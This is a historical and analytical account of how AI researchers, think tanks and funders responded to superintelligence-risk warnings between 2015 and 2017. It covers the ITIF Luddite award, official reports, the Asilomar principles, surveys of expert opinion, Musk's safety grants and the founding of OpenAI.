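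### The ITIF panel and the Luddite award

On 30 June 2015, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes new technology, held a panel on whether superintelligent computers would threaten humanity. The panelists were ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, and four AI researchers: Russell, Nate Soares of MIRI, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon and Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech. Their guesses about when superhuman AI would arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years, according to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), but they generally agreed that researchers should work on making machines perform as designed.

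Veloso was the most doubtful about the technology. She did not expect anyone to combine abilities such as language and planning in one machine, and pointed out that even hair dryers carry some risk. She still wanted more money for research on building protections into AI. Arkin thought practitioners should not have the last word. According to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*, he told the audience that "we are an arrogant crew" and said they needed help. He suggested afterwards that applicants for public research grants should explain the social implications of their work. Arkin was inviting outsiders in, which is almost the reverse of what Gieryn's idea of boundary work would predict.

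Atkinson agreed that safety work should start now, but warned that "doomsday scenarios" could cut off funding or provoke a backlash. He also accused some of the panel of Luddism, although Soares had just said that the call to action was not to stop doing AI. Press accounts of the panel differed too. CIO's *The Terminator question* ran under a headline about scientists playing down the risks, but in the article Atkinson accepts that people should give up even an important benefit if the risk is too high.

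By December Atkinson's tone was much harsher. *The 2015 ITIF Luddite Award Nominees* (ITIF, 2015) listed "alarmists" who touted an AI apocalypse among the year's ten worst enemies of innovation, alongside campaigners against killer robots and states that had banned red-light cameras. The alarmists won the public vote in January with 27%, compared with the 10% each nominee would have received in an even split. *Artificial Intelligence Alarmists Win ITIF's Annual Luddite Award* (ITIF, 2016) did not give the number of voters, and because they were self-selected, the result does not show what any wider group thought. Atkinson admitted that Musk and Hawking were not personally Luddites and that hardly anyone invested as much in AI as Musk did, but he still thought Musk's remark about demons had done harm.

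Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, replied on Christmas Eve. They made these points:

- Turing and Wiener had worried about superhuman machines as well, and if they were Luddites then the word had lost its meaning.
- The bans on biological and chemical weapons had not stopped biology and chemistry from flourishing.
- Safety research needed an early start, for the reason Bensinger had given against Brooks.
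- Investment in AI had reached record levels during the two years in which people had argued about its risks, and Musk had supplied part of it.

The point about investment is the most damaging to ITIF, because Atkinson had made a prediction and events were going against it. It does not prove that the alarm did AI no harm, since investment might have grown even faster without it. But no such harm was visible during the largest boom in the field's history, so the fear of it was a weak reason for calling people names. *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a blog post on the computing profession's own site ACM Ubiquity, called the award "dumb".

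Otherwise the two sides were mostly arguing about different things. Atkinson was attacking apocalyptic talk, while Russell and Tegmark were defending a research agenda, for which they claimed the support of "thousands of AI researchers". There were thousands, but many had signed only the letter on robust and beneficial AI or a separate one against autonomous weapons, and signing either did not mean endorsing Musk's warning that AI was like "summoning the demon". Atkinson had agreed in June that safety research should begin. He and Russell might have disagreed about little if they had left the celebrities out of the debate.

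### Two official reports and the Asilomar principles

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence was launched in 2014 to report on AI every few years for a century. In the launch memo, which Russell and colleagues quote, Horvitz asked whether people might lose control to superintelligences "that do not act in accordance with human wishes", and what research would help. The study's first panel, led by the computer scientist Peter Stone, published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in September 2016. The panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humanity, and spent most of its report on transport, health care, education and other parts of life in a typical North American city.

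A committee of the White House's National Science and Technology Council followed in October with *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The committee agreed with the experts it had consulted that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, because the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the worries were justified. In either case, the committee recommended addressing existing safety and security problems and funding some longer-term research.

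Both groups set superintelligence aside, but for different reasons. Stone's panel was looking about fifteen years ahead, and its finding concerned only imminent danger. Bostrom and Russell had not said that the danger was imminent, so the finding contradicted the headlines but not their argument. The White House committee did consider the longer term, and its reasoning is cleverer but less secure. The same kinds of policy might well be right whether or not the long-term fears are justified, but the amounts could differ enormously. A government that thought extinction a real possibility would presumably spend much more on safety research than one that thought it science fiction.

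In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, which *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (CSER, 2017) called a sequel to the Puerto Rico conference. The participants produced 23 principles, and the organisers kept only those that at least 90% of participants supported. Hassabis, Bengio and Jeff Dean of Google signed the principles, as did Musk and Hawking.

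The 2015 letter did not mention superintelligence, but the Asilomar principles, two years later, include a section on longer-term issues. One principle is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, since there is no consensus on them. Another is to put strict safety measures on systems that improve themselves. A third is that people must plan for the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", with efforts "commensurate with their expected impact". Bengio endorsed the principles, although he had complained in 2015 about claims of extreme danger.

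He was not necessarily endorsing much more than before, because the principle tied effort to expected impact, which is the probability of a risk multiplied by the harm it would do. With about 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% would calculate an expected 75 million deaths and want an enormous effort, while someone who put it at one in a billion would calculate seven or eight and want almost none. Both could sign the principle without changing their minds. Also, a view held by 90% of the people who had accepted an invitation to a conference on beneficial AI could be held by only a small minority of those who had not.

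## Surveys of researchers, 2012 to 2017

A survey is a better guide to what a whole field believes than lists of names or the views of people who accept invitations to conferences on AI risk. Its organisers can choose people for an unrelated reason, such as having published a paper, and ask them all the same questions. The results still depend on the wording and the response rate, and people on both sides of this debate claimed more for their surveys than the wording or response rates supported.

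Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes a poll they ran in 2012 and 2013, before the famous warnings. The other three surveys came afterwards. Etzioni's *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* reports the answers to a single question asked in March 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in May and June 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Walsh surveyed researchers in AI and robotics early in 2017 for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017).

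| Survey | People invited | Replies | Questions about danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | About 550 people in four groups, one of them the 100 most cited AI authors | 170 (31%) | Whether human-level AI would be good or bad for humanity |
| Etzioni | 193 Fellows of the AAAI | 80 (41%) | None |
| Grace and colleagues | 1,634 authors from two machine learning conferences | 352 (21%) | Good or bad outcomes, Russell's argument, and AI safety research |
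| Walsh | AI authors, roboticists and readers of a news site | 200, 101 and 548 (response rates not reported) | None |

### When researchers expected human-level AI

The surveys' term for roughly human-level AI was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but its definition varied. Müller and Bostrom meant a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and Walsh used the same definition. Grace and colleagues defined it more strictly, as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Etzioni asked about superintelligence instead.

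The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of existing by 2040. This date depends a lot on who was surveyed. Of the 170 who replied, 72 had attended conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a small branch of the field that tries to build human-level AI directly. Another 43 had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 26 belonged to the Greek AI association, and only 29 came from the list of the 100 most cited authors. The median date among those 29 was 2050. Some earlier polls had a similar slant. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*, at least two surveys recruited some participants from a part of the AGI conference devoted to the effects of such machines, which probably attracted people who already thought those effects worth discussing.

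Walsh suspected that AGI researchers were predisposed to expect HLMI early, and tested this by surveying people outside that branch. His AI authors gave a median of 2061 for an even chance of HLMI, and his roboticists 2065. Readers of The Conversation, a news site written largely by academics, gave a median of 2039, almost the same as Müller and Bostrom's respondents. On average, the readers considered 36.5 of 70 listed jobs at risk of automation within two decades, compared with 31.1 for the AI authors and 29.0 for the roboticists.

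This is fairly good support for the practitioners' complaint that the public expected too much too soon, although the readers were volunteers who had just finished an article about a program that beat top poker players. Walsh concluded that researchers should dampen public expectations, citing past AI winters as a reason.

Walsh slightly overstated his results when he told Discover that most of his 300 researchers expected human-level machines to take at least another 50 years. The median dates for a 50% chance were 44 years away for the AI authors and 48 for the roboticists. The median researcher in each group also saw a 10% chance of HLMI by about 2035, less than twenty years away. Walsh had used the longer estimate to argue that the problem did not need immediate attention. Anyone who thinks safety work will take several decades would draw the opposite conclusion from the 10% figure.

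Grace and colleagues found that small changes in wording could move the dates by decades. Their respondents' combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance within 45 years. But they instead asked some respondents when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer was 122 years. Machines that can do every task can also do every job, so full automation of jobs cannot come later than HLMI, yet respondents put it 77 years later. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account of the results from the research group that ran the survey, gives another example. Respondents asked for the year when HLMI would have a 50% chance said 40 years from then, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years said 30%.

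The researchers also disagreed widely. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a combined forecast of 30 years until HLMI, while those from North America gave 74. But more than half of respondents guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the timing. The forecasts varied so much that many of these respondents must have been mistaken. Practitioners who told journalists what the field believed were presumably also guessing at their colleagues' views.

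### Etzioni and the question he did not ask

In an article in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016, Etzioni attacked the data in Bostrom's book. He complained that Bostrom relied on groups such as the Greek association and gave neither response rates nor the wording of the questions. Müller and Bostrom's paper gives both, but Etzioni's objection to the choice of people was reasonable. For a better sample, he surveyed the Fellows of the AAAI, researchers honoured for a long record of significant work. The AAAI sent them one question on his behalf, which quoted Bostrom's definition and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

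| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two groups and concluded that for 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He based his headline on this, claiming that the experts did not think it was a threat to humanity. The survey was anonymous, but 44 Fellows, including Hinton and Brooks, chose to give their names. One Fellow commented that superintelligence was probably centuries away, "But not never." Another called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the Donald Trump of AI.

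Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their main objection was that Etzioni had reported what experts thought about a threat without asking them about one. He had asked only for a date, and had treated any date more than 25 years away as a statement that there was no danger.

Etzioni's method counted anyone who answered "more than 25 years" as unworried. Russell was the best counterexample, because he had given that answer in the survey. Bostrom would have fallen into the same category, since he had written that the dates in his own surveys gave too little weight to late arrival. So would Muehlhauser, who had said in his World Economic Forum article that he expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to. Dafoe and Russell added that by the same reasoning people should ignore climate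 change, whose worst effects are also more than 25 years away.

Twenty Fellows answered that superintelligence would never exist, the only answer that rules out fearing it. The other 60 might have thought it would be harmless, deadly or anything in between.

Etzioni had also complained that gloomy predictions often ignore AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared this to accusing nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity. They also pointed out that Bostrom's book predicts enormous benefits if people succeed in controlling AI.

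They were less careful with numbers than with logic in their reply. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the top 100 researchers, and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Only 29 of the 100 had answered, so "more than half" may mean as few as 15 people. The figure also counted outcomes that were "on balance bad", which is far less severe than extinction. They described Etzioni's results as entirely consistent with Bostrom's. Walsh, who was not involved in the dispute, thought the two sets of answers could look similar but that Etzioni's question was too ambiguous to support many conclusions.

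Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for quoting the Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Trump, said he had not meant to endorse the comparison, and reported that Bostrom had accepted an apology by email. He agreed with his critics that personal attacks should be avoided, that scientists should use data to assess claims about AI risk, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He said his article had offered "unique data on this topic", but did not answer the objection that his data were not about risk.

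By November 2019, the magazine had changed the headline to *Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think*. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the article under that title. The new headline is milder but has the same problem, because the Fellows had not said how much of a threat AI was.

Etzioni's survey still has value. His respondents were more eminent than most of Müller and Bostrom's, and his 41% response rate was higher than the other surveys achieved among mainstream AI researchers. None of the 80 expected superintelligence within ten years, which was a fair answer to newspapers that made it sound imminent.

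### How likely a disaster seemed

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The figure for the worst outcome was 18%.

In May 2015, the computer security site Naked Security published *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an ‘existential threat’*, which opens by stating that about 18% of experts in the field held that belief. But Müller and Bostrom state below their survey results that the percentages are means, so the 18% is the average probability that respondents gave, not the share who held that belief.

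The same average probability can come from very different sets of answers. If one expert gives existential catastrophe a 90% chance and nine others give it 10%, the average is 18% and only one of the ten expects a catastrophe. If all ten say 18%, the average is the same but none of them expects one, although all think the risk is serious. Naked Security mistook the average for the share of respondents who expected a catastrophe, then assumed that everyone who had not replied was an optimist. This still left "one in twenty" researchers expecting the end of humanity, roughly 18% of the 31% who had answered, but no such group appears in the data.

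The average also hides a wide gap between the four groups.

| Group | Replies | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 72 | 24% |
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 | 18% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 8% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 6% |

People from the AGI conferences made up 42% of the respondents but contributed about 60% of the total behind the 18% average. The two groups from mainstream AI research together averaged about 7%. That is much lower, but still a remarkable number for scientists to give about the goal of their own field, especially before Hawking or Musk had made any memorable statements about AI.

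Practitioners had expressed such worries even earlier. Müller and Bostrom describe a 1972 poll by the AI researcher Donald Michie of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. Michie asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

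Grace and colleagues asked about much the same five outcomes in 2016, with human extinction as their example of an extremely bad one. The typical respondent was optimistic overall. The median probability was 20% for "extremely good" and 25% for "on balance good", compared with 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad".

People misreported this figure too. In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Scott Alexander wrote that 5% of the experts predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome. The 5% was a median, which means that at least half of the experts gave a probability of 5% or more. Suppose five researchers put the chance of disaster at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median is 5%, the mean is about 15%, and the share who think disaster more likely than not is 20%. Because the 8% from the most cited authors is a mean and the 5% from 2016 is a median,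 comparing them doesn't show that researchers had become calmer.

There is some doubt about what respondents meant by 5%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a later defence of the method, Grace admits that it is not entirely clear which disasters they had in mind, and that some apparently meant something other than literal extinction. She also discusses a 2023 experiment in which people gave probabilities of extinction almost a million times lower after seeing examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace doubts that this explains her results, because someone who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. Her argument seems right, but it supports treating 5% as a sign of real concern, not as a measurement.

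### Accepting Russell's argument but putting it off

The 2016 survey's questions about Russell's reply to Lanier are its most useful part for understanding practitioners' reactions. Respondents read an excerpt with the three steps of his argument about machines that pursue the wrong objective. They then said whether the argument pointed at an important problem, and how valuable it was to work on that problem now, compared with other problems in AI.

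| Is it an important problem? | Share | Value of working on it now | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less than other problems | 22% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | Less | 41% |
| Moderately important | 31% | About the same | 28% |
| Very important | 34% | More | 7% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more | 1.4% |

Altogether, 70% agreed that Russell had identified a problem of at least moderate importance, and 63% thought it less valuable to work on than other problems. These add up to 133%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 33% held both views. LeCun had publicly taken roughly this position when he said people should think about the risk but not act on it yet.

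Researchers broadly accepted the premises of AI safety arguments, but few gave the problem priority, so either side could quote the results it preferred. AI Impacts described the results as broad support for both "the premises and conclusions" of these arguments. But the main conclusion is that more people should work on the problem now, and only 8% thought this work more valuable than other AI research. Etzioni later called the case for worrying now a fringe argument. The survey supports him if he meant that few researchers put the problem ahead of their other problems, but contradicts him if he meant that few saw any merit in the argument.

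Grace and colleagues did not ask respondents to explain their priorities. Respondents may have thought the problem could wait because HLMI was far off, since the median respondent expected it in about 40 years. They may also have agreed with Ng that nobody yet knew how to do useful work on the problem. A belief that the problem was easy enough to leave until later probably explains less, since 42% said it was as hard as other problems in AI, 33% said it was harder and only 26% said it was easier.

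Alexander suggested a less flattering reason in a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, where he disclosed that the survey's lead author was his girlfriend. He compared the respondents to people who agree that the poor need money more than they need luxuries, but keep buying luxuries because giving everything away would be hard and look weird. This may be true of how researchers choose what to work on, but it is less convincing as an explanation of their survey answers, since ticking "more valuable" on a confidential form required no work and carried no risk of looking weird. A simpler explanation is that most of them thought the problem could wait.

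Alexander also tried to estimate how many respondents ought to have been alarmed. He assumed that 50% saw at least a 10% chance of human-level AI within ten years, that about 40% thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not, and that 70% agreed with Russell. Multiplying these figures gives 14% who held all three views, yet only 5% called the problem one of the most important in the field. He acknowledged that he didn't have the individual answers, and without them the calculation is very loose. The share who held all three views could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. Someone could also hold all three and still think a disaster unlikely, because a 10% chance of human-level AI within a decade leaves a 90% chance that it takes longer.

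The field was divided over runaway progress, an idea that Chollet would soon call impossible. Respondents read an argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Half thought the argument unlikely to be broadly correct, 29% thought it likely, and 21% put the chances at about even. But their median estimate of the chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI was only 10%.

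Alexander found this puzzling and wondered whether respondents had misunderstood the term "intelligence explosion", but the term does not appear in the wording that AI Impacts published. The two questions were also about different things, because technological progress could speed up tenfold over five years without any machine becoming vastly better than people at everything within two years.

Respondents were more favourable to AI safety research in general. According to Grace and colleagues, 48% thought society should give it more priority than it did, and only 12% thought it should get less. (The rounded figures in their table add up to 47% and 11%.) This is compatible with the 63% who thought Russell's problem less valuable to work on than other problems, because that question was about a single problem and compared it with others, not with the priority society already gave it.

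Grace and colleagues defined AI safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving what they can do. Their examples included research on long-term existential risk, but also making algorithms easier for people to understand and policy research on how the public could benefit most from AI. A researcher worried only about self-driving cars could easily have asked for more safety research under this definition.

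The two questions also differed in that respondents compared Russell's problem with other problems in AI, but compared safety research with its existing level. If 1% of AI researchers work on safety, someone who wants to triple that to 3% can still believe that most of the other 97% are doing something more valuable. The 48% figure is therefore evidence that many machine learning researchers favored more safety research, but not that nearly half the field was worried about extinction.

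### What respondents thought people misunderstood

Grace and colleagues also asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?* (Grace 2017) reports that 118 people answered, and that most of them thought the concerns were largely due to misunderstanding. Of these, 74 described the most important mistakes. One person sorted their descriptions into categories and another checked them, with some answers counted in more than one category.

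| Misunderstanding | Answers |
|---|---|
| Underestimating how far away human-level AI is at the current rate | 13 |
| Thinking AI will control people or be in conflict with them | 11 |
| Overestimating the state of the art in other ways | 10 |
| Underestimating how far AI is from general, open-ended tasks | 9 |
| Expecting people to become obsolete | 7 |
| Too much influence from fiction | 7 |
| Expecting AI to be human-like or sentient | 6 |
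| Expecting sudden or surprising events | 5 |
| Thinking AI will go outside its programming | 5 |
| Influence of poor reporting | 5 |

Among the smaller categories, four respondents said people mistakenly equated intelligence with something else, which was also Etzioni's main complaint in 2014. Two thought people overestimated how far away strong AI was.

The listed complaints closely resemble the published rebuttals by Brooks, Ng and Etzioni, so those essays were apparently a fair sample of what less famous researchers thought. The respondents' main complaint was that people misjudged the technology. The three categories about how limited AI still was account for 32 mentions, compared with 12 for fiction and poor reporting, including the *Terminator* pictures.

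Most respondents put the concerns down to misunderstanding, though 70% accepted Russell's argument. The two answers can be consistent because the question about concerns was very broad. As Grace admitted, "people's concerns" covered both Russell's worry about systems that optimise the wrong function and reporters' worries about killer sex robots. Someone could accept Russell's argument and also believe that most of the public was worried about something silly. Many practitioners had said more or less this in public.

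Grace thought it would be "truly shocking" if she were right and the researchers wrong about the state of the art, and tentatively concluded that general AI was probably further away than she had thought. But she suspected that some respondents had misdiagnosed the disagreement. AI researchers often assume that nobody should worry about a problem decades before it is likely to arise, so they infer that anyone who is worried must expect dangerous AI soon. Etzioni had drawn that inference about Bostrom a year earlier, and Russell's answer to the survey of Fellows shows that it can be badly wrong.

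### The people who did not answer

All of these surveys could suffer from non-response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who do not. The risk was greatest for Müller and Bostrom's survey. They signed their invitation and told recipients that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*. Two of the four groups surveyed had attended conferences that one or both of them organised. They urged people to reply even if they thought the exercise "futile or misguided", but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused. Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at one of those conferences, told them that he would not think of responding to "such a biased questionnaire", and that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided.

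To find out whether others had declined to take part for similar reasons, Müller and Bostrom personally emailed 28 people who had not replied and urged them to respond. Three did. On average, these three expected HLMI somewhat earlier than the original respondents, so Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected it later, though they conceded that three people were too few for a confident judgement. The check is even weaker on danger, because they compared only the dates. The 25 people who still did not respond were also the most likely to share Dreyfus's opinion.

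Grace and colleagues took more care to avoid a skewed sample. They kept the survey to about 12 minutes, offered payment, and did not mention its content in the invitation, which made it hard for people to decline on the grounds that AI risk was nonsense. They also used public information to compare people who replied with people who did not.

| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Average citations | 2,740 | 4,528 |
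| Average years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% |

Grace and colleagues understate these differences by calling them small. The respondents had on average about 40% fewer citations and two and a half fewer years of experience, and both differences were statistically significant. The survey therefore leaned somewhat towards junior researchers. This probably did not distort the dates much, since neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI. But Grace and colleagues reported no such test for the questions about danger, Russell's argument or safety research. If eminent researchers were more dismissive of these concerns, as a reader of Etzioni's article might suspect, the 70% figure is too high.

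Of the researchers invited, 21.5% responded, and 70% of those accepted Russell's argument. If half of the nonrespondents would also have accepted it, the overall figure would be about 54% (0.215 × 70% + 0.785 × 50%). If only 30% of them would have, it would be about 39%. Acceptance could therefore have been a minority view in the whole group, but it would have been a fringe view only if nonrespondents differed very greatly from respondents. The gap between acceptance and priority is more reliable because it compares the same respondents' answers to two questions. If people who cared about AI risk were more likely to respond, both figures would have been too high, yet priority was still low.

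Grace offered better evidence on this point in a later defence. In her 2023 survey, respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of disaster as everyone else, so AI safety enthusiasts alone cannot have produced that result. This makes a severe bias in 2016 less likely but does not rule it out.

The choice of conferences also limited the 2016 survey, for which Grace and colleagues invited only authors from NIPS and ICML. These conferences were the centre of the machine learning boom, but their authors did not represent robotics or the older symbolic branches of AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a complaint from Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, that even the much wider 2023 survey left out the conferences on AI and ethics. Her objection applies more strongly to the 2016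 survey because it covered only two conferences.

### Why the surveys cannot show what the celebrities did

In 2016, respondents read the argument in the form that practitioners were most likely to respect. The excerpt was attributed to Russell, whom most of them would have known from the field's standard textbook. In it, he began by dismissing "spooky emergent consciousness" and then discussed utility functions and unconstrained variables. He did not mention extinction, and described the possible result only as "highly undesirable". The 70% agreed with a colleague's technical point, and it is impossible to know how many would have agreed with Musk's remark about demons.

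None of the four surveys tested whether respondents' acceptance of an argument depended on who made it. The organisers could have done so by showing half of the respondents the excerpt with Russell's name and the other half the same words with Musk's. The surveys also did not ask whether a famous person's warning had made respondents more or less willing to take the subject seriously, and they did not measure respectability. AI Impacts noted that it is hard to tell from what researchers say aloud whether the worried ones are a loud minority or the visible part of a larger group. The answers to the 2016 survey suggest that a larger group accepted the argument, but they cannot show why the rest of that group had kept quiet.

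The polls also don't allow a reliable comparison of opinions before and after the warnings. Müller and Bostrom's poll is the only one of the four from before 2014, and it differed from the 2016 survey in its definition of HLMI, its choice of participants and its method of averaging answers. Older polls are even harder to compare. At a 2006 conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of 123 participants said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In 2016, only 25% of the AAAI Fellows said "never" about superintelligence, which is more demanding. That might reflect a real change of opinion, but the 2006 audience included graduate students and a few theoreticians, while the Fellows were senior researchers answering a different question.

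Even if researchers had answered an identical survey before and after the warnings, the cause of any change in their views would have been uncertain. Deep learning transformed the field in the years between, and DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players two months before Grace and colleagues sent out their questions. There is no earlier figure for acceptance of the argument that respondents judged, because Russell did not write it until November 2014, a few weeks after Musk's remark about demons.

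## Money, jobs and research papers

Changing subject shows more commitment than ticking "very important" on a survey form, because a researcher who does so may give up years of work. By 2016, about 300 people and teams had applied for grants in AI safety research, and some of the best deep learning laboratories were paying people to do it. Yet only 8% of the researchers surveyed that year thought Russell's problem more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

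### Musk's $10 million

Musk announced his gift to the Future of Life Institute on 15 January 2015, soon after the Puerto Rico conference. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He added that he agreed with them. Practitioners often complained that Musk did not work in AI, but here he relied on the authority of people who did. According to CSER (2015), most of the money would fund technical AI research, and the rest would fund related work in fields such as economics, law and ethics.

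On 30 March the Future of Life Institute (2015) reported about 300 applications requesting a total of about $100 million. That was more than 16 times the $6 million of Musk's money available in the first round. Expert reviewers invited roughly the best quarter of applicants to send full proposals by 17 May, and the institute announced 37 winners on 1 July.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had made AI risk a priority that March, added $1,186,000 to the round because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. One of its advisers, Dario Amodei, joined the review panel. He was then a deep learning researcher in Ng's group at Baidu and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

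The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists every grant, and they fall into three kinds.

| Kind of grant | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Research projects | 32 | $4.76 million |
| Research centre led by Bostrom | 1 | $1.5 million |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45 million |

These amounts add up to about $6.7 million, although the same report gives the total as $7.1 million and a later Future of Life Institute page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. Grants to research projects ranged from $20,000 to $342,727, which went to Russell, with a median of about $130,000. Bostrom's centre, which Oxford shared with Cambridge, received more than a fifth of the money. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) said the grant would make Bostrom's institute the world's largest working on the prospect of smarter-than-human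 machines.

Thirty of the 37 winners worked at universities or academic research institutes, but nobody seems to have published a count of how many were new to the subject. In a follow-up eighteen months into the projects, Open Philanthropy judged that eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that already took AI risk seriously. It thought they would probably have done similar work anyway. Russell, Bart Selman and Daniel Weld were not new to the subject either. Selman had co-chaired the AAAI study, and Weld had written the 1994 paper on safety with Etzioni. Going by the names, about fifteen of the others were computer scientists established in other specialities, with no obvious record of research on long-term risk, though that number is rough because it depends on who counts as established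 and what counts as a record.

Several of these newcomers had public doubts about superintelligence. Manuela Veloso won $200,000 to make AI systems explain their decisions. The institute announced the grant the day after the ITIF panel at which she had been the most sceptical speaker. Dietterich, who soon afterwards joked about "Smartonium", won the same amount for a project on what he called "unknown unknowns", things in the world that a system's designers never anticipated. In the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he describes a system that detects when something unexpected has happened, asks people for help, and makes sure its actions are safe before it tries to score well.

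Winning a grant is weak evidence that a researcher accepted existential risk, because some of the projects would suit anyone who wanted a reliable robot. Fuxin Li of Georgia Tech, for example, wanted to predict when a deep network was about to be wrong. Changes to a picture too slight for people to see can sharply increase such a network's errors, and a robot that could estimate its own confidence could hold back from a dangerous manoeuvre. Ramana Kumar at Cambridge proposed to build simple models of programs that rewrite themselves, a project that makes little sense to someone who thinks self-improving AI is a fantasy. Such a program should ideally have a proof that its successor will act safely. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent and sufficiently strong proof system can prove its own consistency, so the program has no straightforward way to verify a successor that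 reasons as it does.

Some grant winners may not have changed their research. After the round, Open Philanthropy became more worried about proposals that mention safety but continue work the researchers would have done anyway. It didn't say which proposals it meant, and the published abstracts don't give enough detail to tell. For example, André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon had already used a verification tool on a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and he proposed to extend it to systems that include AI. That might be a real change of direction or a small extension of his earlier work.

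The grants were also too small to pay for much of anyone's time. Many lasted three years and averaged around $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy thought was less than the cost of one graduate student. Reviewers had advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were part of the reason, and perhaps also part of why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. This gap seriously weakens the grants as evidence of how practitioners reacted, because the boom was in deep learning. Musk's money reached researchers in verification, planning and multi-agent systems more easily than the colleagues of LeCun and Hinton.

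By early 2017 the winners had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Both totals could include relabelled work, so they are weak evidence of new research. A better sign is that an official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell then argued for putting language like that of Musk's programme into one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy did not know whether Musk's programme had played any part in this.

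### OpenAI

Musk gave nearly four times as much to OpenAI, a laboratory that would build advanced AI. It announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company, and *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprints the press release. Its stated goal was to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to make money. The announcement, which The Next Web quotes, also gave a reason that sounds like a milder version of Musk's warnings. AI might one day match people at virtually every intellectual task, and it was hard to imagine "how much it could damage society if built or used incorrectly".

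OpenAI's founders included its research director, Ilya Sutskever, a former Google research scientist, and its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, Fortune (2015) reported. Musk co-chaired the company with Sam Altman of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Backers including Amazon's cloud business and the Indian firm Infosys promised $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. According to Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, Musk himself contributed about $38 million. That was less than 4% of the sum promised.

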